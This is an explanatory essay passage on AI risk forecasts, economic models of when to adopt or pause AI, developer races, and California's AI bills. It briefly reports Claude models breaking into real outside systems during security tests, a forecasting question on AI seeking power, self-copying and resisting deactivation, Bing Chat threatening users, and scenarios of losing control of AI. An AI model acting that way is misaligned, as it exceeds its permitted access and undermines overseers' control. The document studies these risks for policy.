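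Events have already settled at least one of the 2023 cruxes. It asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved problems on two famous lists, Hilbert's problems and the Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic had put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median concerned participant had put it at 10. Even in late 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which Live Science covered in *Why would you ruin your career?*

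If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, this result should have changed almost nobody's view of the risk. The question had scored 0.29 per cent of the maximum for the concerned group and zero for the sceptics. Both groups already expected AI to surpass people at most economically useful mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 and 90 per cent, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

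Another crux, which is close to being resolved, is whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after the system had sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, so people may disagree about whether this counts as seeking power. The METR question has a stricter condition, because an evaluator has to find that models can also copy themselves and resist deactivation.

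Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. A forecaster who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming version of an event, while a sceptic imagines one that only just meets the definition. They may then seem to disagree about what the event would mean because they are imagining different versions of it.

Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel both raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both groups consider a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050. But these surveys do not show whether the 2023 participants updated as they had predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as more questions reach their deadlines in 2030.

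The 2023 study offers a little evidence that people are poor at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet a few changed them substantially within weeks because politicians had started to take notice. One went from 60 per cent to 30, partly for this reason. If people do predict this poorly, a funder cannot rely on their answers to choose which research to fund.

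### Are the probabilities reliable enough to guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a sound probability has to come from the frequency of similar events or from a well-tested theory. Extinction by AI has neither, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that look more precise than they are. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions does not show that they can judge such a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government needs reasons that people can examine before it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's intuition is not such a reason.

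One result in the 2023 study supports this view. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the existential risk after such disasters was 37 per cent. When they spent an hour on almost the same question, it was 17 per cent, which is lower than their estimate without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent.

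One reply is that a government relies on probabilities even if it refuses to state them. If it turns down the 20-unit mitigation in the two-state example, it is acting as though the chance of a catastrophe is below 4 per cent. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people challenge it, which is a good reason to do so, but does not make the estimate accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise favouring policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which is close to robust decision making. Their objection is strongest against expensive measures that are justified if the risk is 20 per cent but not if it is 0.12 per cent, and it matters much less for measures that both groups would support.

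Others hope to improve the estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In that study, American engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability, and combining the results. This method answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because people can examine each step and replace a doubtful number.

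But the method requires engineers to know in advance how a system can fail. A reactor has one purpose and a limited number of parts, whereas an AI system can do many things in places its developers never considered. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, although nobody agrees on what that is. They list testing risk models against reality among the unsolved problems.

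Breaking the risk into steps may be useful even if nobody trusts the overall estimate. Blake and Yael could compare their estimates for each step and find the one that accounts for most of their disagreement. A study of that step would have a better chance of changing their minds than another general debate about extinction. If the step was how well a particular safeguard works, the answer could also change what they would do.

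## What do models of AI development say about learning first?

While researchers look for evidence that could change Blake's or Yael's mind, companies keep building and selling AI systems. Since 2023, economists and philosophers have built formal models of how fast this should happen. Some conclude that people should adopt AI slowly to learn about its dangers first, and others that faster adoption would reveal the dangers sooner.

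In these models, "learning" can mean finding out how dangerous AI is, through risk research, or finding out how to make it safer, through safety research.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would strike at a random date and harm every sector using the technology. Some sectors could then go back to the old technology, but others would be stuck with the new one. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

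Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each quiet year makes it less likely. If μ is the probability that a disaster lies ahead, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In simplified form, a sector should switch once

gain per year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the loss covers all later years.

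Suppose μ starts at 0.3, λ is 0.2, η is 0.5, and switching brings each sector 1 unit a year. A sector that would lose 50 units if it got stuck should switch after about 3 years, when μ drops below 0.2. One that would lose 100 units should wait about 7 years, and one that would lose 500 should wait about 15. (These figures are invented, and they hold gains and losses fixed over time, whereas both grow in the full model.) Adoption should therefore be gradual, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that under reasonable conditions it should speed up only once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

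They also find that a technology that improves faster should often be adopted more slowly. The damage it could do grows with its abilities, and because its benefits keep growing for a long time, a short delay reduces their total value only slightly. This result requires the damage in each sector to exceed the benefit, and it may not hold in the first years, when faster improvement can justify more adoption.

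Unregulated companies may adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also start in the wrong sectors, since a social media platform can profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may help to ban the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough.

The case for delay depends on what Kolstad called passive learning, in which evidence arrives at the same rate however few people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity, though they argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. Their model also treats a year without a disaster as evidence about the technology as a whole. But AI developers replace their systems within months, so such a year is only weak evidence about the systems that come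 next.

### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using AI. There are two periods. A planner chooses how widely to use AI in the first, as a share *x* of full use. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out with probability *x* before choosing again. If no harm appears, the probability that AI is harmful falls from μ to

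μ(1 − *x*) ÷ (1 − μ*x*)

For instance, a quiet first period at half of full use lowers a probability of 0.3 to about 0.18. With no use, the probability stays at 0.3 however long the planner waits.

In an example with invented numbers, full use of AI brings 1 unit of benefit per period and, if AI is harmful, 3 units of damage. A unit in the second period counts for 0.9 of a unit in the first. The table shows how widely the planner should use AI in the first period.

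| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning possible | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | full use | full use | full use |
| 30% | full use | full use | 59% of full use |
| 35% | none | full use | 46% of full use |
| 45% | none | full use | none |

If the planner can withdraw AI later, it is worth trying even at a 45 per cent chance of harm. The planner expects to lose 0.35 units in the first period, but has a 55 per cent chance of learning that AI is safe and gaining from it in the second, which is worth 0.495. In general, with benefit *b*, damage *d* and discount factor δ, full use is best when μ is below (1 + δ)*b* ÷ (*d* + δ*b*), which here is 49 per cent. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff equation requires a plus.)

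If the planner cannot reverse use after seeing what the first period reveals, a smaller start is better at 30 per cent, where someone who expected to learn nothing would go straight to full use. At 35 per cent, a partial start is better than none, because a limited trial may provide enough good news to justify full use later.

Gans is concerned mainly with job losses, misinformation and threats to computer security, which a society can survive and respond to. The argument is persuasive for these harms, some of which appear only when many people use a system, just as the rare side effects of the 1976 flu vaccine appeared only after millions of injections. But the model always includes a second period, when people can act on what they learned in the first. They could not do so after a catastrophe that killed everyone or left AI permanently beyond human control.

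Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning". It fits some dangers of AI but not others. The AI Security Institute could measure AI's hacking ability on simulated networks, but nobody can find out in a laboratory what AI will do to employment. Gans adds that a government that chooses delay should make sure the research actually happens, and one that chooses speed needs ways to limit harm once it appears.

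### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator may have to allow both for evidence that comes from expanding a technology and for evidence that comes with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that learns in both ways. In the model, expansion is irreversible, and the developer may know more than the regulator. The developer is also inclined to take more risk than is good for society, because it gains disproportionately if the technology turns out well or suffers less than others if it turns out badly.

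The regulator can respond with an *adaptive speed limit*, a maximum scale for each date that depends on what it has learned so far. It might let a developer serve a million people in the first year and 10 million in the second, but keep the limit at a million if the first users suffer harm. To find the right limit, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only the information it has.

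Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator that doesn't know what the developer will learn or the developer's exact motives. The regulator judges each rule by the worst result for society that any combination of knowledge and motives could produce. Their first theorem is that no rule does better by this standard than the speed limit.

The proof starts from the possibility that the developer knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no rule can beat the regulator's own best path, so no rule can guarantee a better outcome than that path. The speed limit guarantees an outcome at least this good because a better-informed developer only improves it. A developer that stays below the limit has a reason to be careful, such as bad news or the hope of learning more. Caution that is worthwhile for a developer inclined to take risks is also worthwhile for everyone else.

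The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only rule that both offers such a guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it. A rule with the same limit that charged developers more for staying below it could offer the same guarantee. But the regulator would later do better by dropping the charge, which would push developers to expand even when they had good reason to stop.

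Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this thinking to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They write that, in hindsight, the letter "seems premature" because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They add that AI may still be some distance from justifying any policy action.

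That is a judgement about how things turned out, and it does not follow from the theorems. A pause could have been a reasonable precaution in 2023 even though the systems that followed did little harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo were also writing in June 2026, before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. A regulator also cannot work out from the theorems where to set the limit. If its beliefs about AI are badly wrong, the limit will be too. The guarantee covers only a single developer that is too eager to expand.

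Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results also hold if a harmful technology can become harmless while people wait, for example through safety research. The best limit will be different, because waiting then gives people time to reduce the danger, not only to find out whether the technology is harmful.

### Waiting while AI becomes safer

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long it is worth waiting for that reduction. He considers AI that could cure all diseases and reverse ageing if it worked as intended, and could kill everyone if it did not. He counts only the interests of people now alive.

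The simplest version is a choice between launching such an AI immediately and never doing so. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years more. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The figure depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If the AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

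A more realistic choice is when to launch. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while about one person in 40 dies of other causes. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls continuously at rate *r*, Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. The table applies it to a range of cases.

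| Chance of catastrophe if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

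People should wait to launch AI as long as each extra year's reduction in risk outweighs the loss from deaths among those who would have benefited. For example, if a risk of 20 per cent falls by 10 per cent a year, it drops at first by 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths are equivalent to a loss of 1.9 points a year. After eight months, the risk is down to 18.6 per cent and the yearly gain from waiting equals the yearly loss, so people should launch.

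The same comparison explains why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the initial risk is 80 per cent. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, most of the danger is gone within two years. If it falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, people now alive will die long before waiting does them much good, so they should launch at once. The longest worthwhile delay, about 20 years, comes when the risk falls by 2 or 3 per cent a year.

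Other assumptions change the date but not the pattern. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who discounts future years of life at 3 per cent should wait 2.6 years instead of eight months. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. In that case, he favours building the system quickly and slowing down just before its full release, when a pause is most useful. The pause often lasts between a few months and a few years.

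In most of these versions, safety research lowers the danger on a known schedule. In a final model, Bostrom separates measuring the danger from reducing it. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the risk at that moment. A single test before any safety work would move the estimated risk from 50 per cent to about 20 if the system passed, or to about 80 if it failed, without making the system any safer. Testing lets developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which is better than fixing a date in advance.

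#### Whose lives count

These results depend heavily on counting only people now alive. Suppose instead that only humanity's survival matters, and that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending it each year (an invented figure). If the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this wider perspective if they made extinction less likely.

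In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls the position that Bostrom's paper supports abhorrent. Haggstrom argues that hardly anyone would accept a high chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Many people also care about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's people before anyone launched an AI that carried such a risk, and is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all.

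Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the 97 per cent threshold, a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would then be acceptable, as long as the survivors lived another 1,400 years. Few people would agree, even if they cared only about those now alive.

In the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. In the comments, a reader objected that people have values that a count of life years leaves out, such as not wanting the world to end. Bostrom agreed but thought this preference needed a different analysis. The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development into secret military projects, and it recommends no particular policy. Its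 best-supported point is that delay also leads to deaths, which a fair comparison has to count. The thresholds and dates are of little use for deciding what governments should do, because most people would reject the values behind them.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Bostrom assumes that decision makers know how quickly safety research lowers the risk, but nobody has measured this. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise before learning this rate. One promise is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month. The other is a deadline for AI to reach each level of ability, so that a foreign rival does not take the lead.

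Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that has published proposals for slowing AI development. Its example starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan adds that the developer uses 50 per cent of its computing power to build stronger AI, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers, and that its computing power doubles every six months.

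The danger at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down exposes people to each model for longer without reducing the total danger from the steps, so it helps only if the extra time produces useful safety research. In one slowdown that Gan tests, cutting the computing power for building stronger AI raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the research achieves nothing.

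With no safety knowledge, the danger of running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it almost six times. That would take at least 17.2 months, at 2.9 months per halving, even if the developer did only safety research. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

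Gan then describes a plan that can keep them, called "learn-then-replay". Here "learn" means building up safety knowledge, not measuring the risk. For a year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research instead of building stronger AI. It then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so that path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

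The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes. At that level it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over five years, and the loss comes early because they receive nothing for the first 30 months. If safety research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed, Gan does not know whether any plan would work.

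Better evidence about how well safety research works would make it possible to keep the promises with a smaller loss of services. A regulator that could rule out research productivity below the scenario's assumed level could use a shorter learning period of 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent of five-year services. If productivity is exactly as assumed, this plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, whereas the longer period would leave 2 per cent.

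The same evidence is less useful for other decisions. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers rules that fix the share of computing power for safety research. In the cases tested, choosing such a rule before knowing how safety research works is only slightly worse than choosing it afterward, unless the research also makes AI more capable. A regulator could therefore set a minimum share now and wait for better evidence before promising a particular level of risk.

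Gan's results mostly support an earlier pause than Bostrom prefers. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause for safety research works best at the very start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, because what researchers learn then makes every later model safer. A pause nine months in is better only if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves and early knowledge also loses half its value. Even then, the chance of catastrophe is 27 per cent with the later pause, compared with 30 per cent with the early one. The case for a late pause therefore depends on how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones.

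Gan calls these percentages "judgments, not estimates", and bases the productivity of safety research on the AI Futures Project's opinion that a particular set of rules would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers put the danger far lower, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts and that the developer obeys the rules. The returns to extra safety research are a guess too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies the same set-up to competing developers, assumes that quadrupling the share of computing power for safety research makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

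The logic is more useful than the figures. It also shows that monthly limits are less strict than they sound. Gan's ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, but if the danger stayed at that level for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent.

### Racing a rival

Gan represents the rival by a fixed deadline, but a real rival reacts. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers who each want to be the first to deploy a very powerful AI. The winner pays a cost *I* and the AI is worth *V*, of which the loser gets a share *s*. The AI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both developers suffer a loss *D*. Their expected results are

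first: (1 − *s*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: *s*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Each developer would rather be first whenever *V* exceeds *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*s*)π). But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *s*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because developers in it will race to deploy something they expect to leave them worse off.

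Suppose the loser gets nothing, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 units and a catastrophe costs each developer 1,000. Each developer will race for any prize above 12.5 units, even though deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 262.5. If a catastrophe would cost each developer 10,000 instead, deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 2,512.5, but they will still race for any prize above 12.5. Research showing that a catastrophe would be ten times worse would be worth nothing to either developer, because it would not change what they do.

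Tan predicts that even a serious accident would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would remain. Fear of catastrophe can intensify the race if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose a developer believes its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units, this belief adds 100 units to the value of going first, ten times the cost of deployment.

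Sharing the prize would reduce the incentive to race, but in this example the loser would need 49 per cent of it to close the suicide region. Tan also proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment. Liability might deter them beforehand, but nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

The pessimism comes from assuming that if one developer holds back, the other deploys anyway and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. If holding back would lead the rival to hold back too, the risk of catastrophe would affect the developer's choice. Tan describes a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham and others in which developers can reliably cooperate if the danger exceeds the advantage of being first, but argues that the model applies only before a race has begun. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies rivals who can adjust their speed as they go. When they start level,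 mutual restraint and a permanent race can both be stable under some conditions, and both firms prefer restraint. Higher risk, greater patience and faster safety progress all favour restraint. Whether evidence of danger would slow a race therefore depends on whether each developer believes the other would respond.

Developers may also learn about each other rather than about the danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares races in which developers know nobody's abilities, only their own, or everyone's. Developers who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the leader's position is secure and the follower has little hope of winning. If they learn that they are close, they may cut corners on safety to win. This second effect is stronger when a small lead almost guarantees victory, and publishing everyone's abilities then makes a disaster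 more likely than keeping them private. When a small lead is less decisive, publishing them makes everyone better off.

Public tests of AI systems can show a government that a system is dangerous, but they can also show a competitor that it has nearly caught up. A regulator worried about a close race could collect the results without publishing the rankings.

### Which assumptions favour waiting

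| What the answer depends on | Favours waiting | Favours proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Where evidence of harm comes from | Time and laboratory tests | Widespread use |
| Whether people can withdraw the technology | No | Yes |
| How fast safety research lowers a high initial risk | At a moderate rate | Hardly at all, or so fast that a short delay is enough |
| Whose interests count | Future generations as well | Only people now alive |
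| How dangerous existing systems are during a pause | Not very | Very |
| What a rival does if one developer holds back | Holds back too | Deploys anyway and takes the prize |

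## Should governments wait for evidence before regulating AI?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train would have had to publish how they prevented large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down. The bill would also have made them liable for catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee their work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Supporters and opponents both said they wanted policy based on evidence, but they disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

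### The case for waiting

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had opposed the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes their letter to Newsom, in which they called the methods for understanding and reducing AI risk "still in their infancy". They thought the bill concentrated on extreme scenarios and largely ignored already observable harms, such as disinformation and deepfakes made without consent.

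Zoe Lofgren, who led the group, had explained the objections more fully in an earlier letter to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or new weapons. She also objected that the bill based liability on safety tests and official guidance that did not exist yet, so a company could not be confident that it was complying. This second objection is strong, but it concerns the quality of the tests rather than the size of the risk, so someone who thought catastrophe was likely could accept it and conclude that the state should pay for better tests.

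Badly aimed rules can do harm. Lofgren expected developers to stop publishing open-source models if they were liable for how others used them, which would hurt small companies that cannot afford to build their own. In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added that the bill would do little to stop weapons makers, who could download a model released in another state. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objects that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

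These drawbacks of regulation were also predictions. Lofgren's main evidence that companies would withhold models was a single case, Meta's decision not to release some of its AI systems in Europe. A legislator who demands proof of catastrophic harm before regulating should apply a similar standard to predictions that regulation will drive companies away.

Bad rules can also be hard to repeal. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulators to protect their own position, and they would then have a reason to defend the rule. An expiry date makes a law easier to undo, because the law lapses unless legislators renew it. This can strengthen the case for acting early, as in the two-state example, where acting at once became slightly better than waiting when the government could recover half the cost of an unnecessary mitigation.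 But companies that have already left may not come back after the law lapses.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI was heading.

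The objection about size is a better argument for a broader bill than for no bill, since a rule that covers only the largest models can still reduce the danger they pose. Wiener replied, in a press release on the California State Senate website, that the message described the risks as urgent while calling for caution, and that companies had otherwise made only voluntary promises. The bill was also milder than some of its critics suggested. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum" and noted that it did not require a licence to train a model.

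### How waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing

Casper and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper partly in response to the veto. They argue that if a government insists on evidence before regulating, it may never get that evidence, because AI companies hold much of it and have little reason to share it.

One of their examples is Bing Chat, which Microsoft released in February 2023. The chatbot was sometimes aggressive and even threatened users. Other developers could have learned from an account of the decisions that caused this, but Microsoft fixed the problem and never published one. Companies may also avoid putting such problems in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a design fault in an email, because an opposing lawyer could later use it in court.

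Outsiders can test some models, but companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report also cites a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society.

In the two-state example, a study that was right 60 per cent of the time could never change the government's decision, while one that was right 80 per cent of the time was worth about 4.5 units. Suppose the information AI companies publish voluntarily is as reliable as the first study, and their private records are as reliable as the second. A government that relies on the published information will never act, however dangerous AI is. Even before it has enough evidence to justify the mitigation, it should adopt a rule that requires companies to disclose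 their private records, if the rule costs less than 4.5 units.

Casper and colleagues therefore apply different standards to substantive regulation, which limits *what* developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits *how* they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner.

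They propose 15 measures of the second kind, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, whistleblower protection, and reports of serious incidents. In reply to the complaint about paperwork, they note that leading companies have already promised to take some of the most burdensome measures. That is a good answer for those companies, but it does little to address the burden on smaller ones.

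Some critics fear the information would lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. Their answer assumes policymakers will respond sensibly. If a government is likely to overreact to any alarming report, Good's theorem no longer guarantees that the report will do more good than harm.

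Lofgren and Eshoo opposed SB 1047 but favored some measures of this kind. They supported its whistleblower protections and called its public reporting requirements a positive change. They disagreed with Casper and colleagues mostly about whether a bill that combined these measures with liability was worth passing.

### How strong are the historical examples?

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess which of three quotations is about tobacco, which is about the climate and which is about AI. The quotations sound alike, but people with good reasons to wait would use much the same words as people with bad ones. The AI quotation, that current evidence does not justify a precaution, is almost identical to a passage about open-source models in Lofgren's letter to Wiener. That passage refers to a federal report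 that advised monitoring the models rather than restricting them for the time being, so Lofgren was relying on a study's conclusion and not making an excuse to avoid study.

Tobacco is the best-documented case of deliberate delay. The California report recounts that a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a 52 per cent higher death rate among smokers. Cigarette companies confirmed the danger in their own research, but publicly stressed the uncertainty and funded organisations that would call for more studies. The first federal rule came in 1966 and required only a mild warning on each packet. This is a good reason to distrust an industry that calls for more research into its own products. It is a weaker argument for acting before any harm has occurred, because smoking was already causing deaths that doctors could count.

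Fossil fuels are a closer parallel to AI, because the evidence consisted of predictions. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice. Exxon's scientists later forecast warming fairly accurately, while the company described such forecasts as speculative. But independent scientists had reached similar conclusions, so governments did not need the companies' files to learn of the danger. Outsiders depend more on AI companies, because they can't inspect an unreleased model the way they can measure the air. Better disclosure would not have settled climate policy, though. Economists in the 1990s took warming for granted and still disagreed about how much to cut emissions at first.

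Casper and colleagues also mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The good record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. It should not have reassured them much, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row 39 per cent of the time. Similarly, a few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the yearly risk is low.

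The California report adds the example of the early internet, whose designers expected a small community of trusted users. Researchers had warned about security for years before 1988, when a student's program got out of control and infected 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its basic weaknesses were difficult to remove. A failure to regulate can therefore be as hard to undo as a bad regulation. But the report doesn't estimate how much stricter rules would have slowed the internet's growth, which an opponent of early regulation would want to know.

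In all these cases the danger turned out to be real. A fair sample would also include false alarms, such as the 1976 warnings of a swine flu pandemic. The examples show that companies can hide or dispute evidence for decades, but they don't show how often a call for more evidence is reasonable.

### Rules whose main product is evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also announced that Fei-Fei Li and other researchers would help develop a "science-based trajectory analysis" of advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This work led to the California report, published in June 2025, which found that experts still disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly or extremely fast, and whether society-wide harm was decades or months away. Nine months after the veto, the state still did not know how large the risk was, but it had a plan for gathering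 evidence.

The report's motto is "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies would publish how they assess and reduce risks, and independent researchers would have legal protection when they tested models. Employees could report dangers without losing their jobs, and developers and users would report harmful events to the government. The report does not endorse any particular bill. It argues that evidence should include models, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. That comparison makes predicting AI's harms look too easy, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and there is no such theory of how advanced AI will behave.

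Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's two lead writers, argued with 16 co-authors in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised that article for proposing vague milestones and for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to AI companies. Yet two of those five, Li and Percy Liang, later helped lead or advise the California report, which recommended several of the duties that Casper and colleagues wanted. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group argued in *Science* that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as follow it. By then the two groups largely agreed on disclosure, although they could still disagree about how much evidence a burdensome restriction requires.

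### What the new state laws could reveal

California adopted this approach in SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis describes it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

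| Duty | Law | What it could reveal | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
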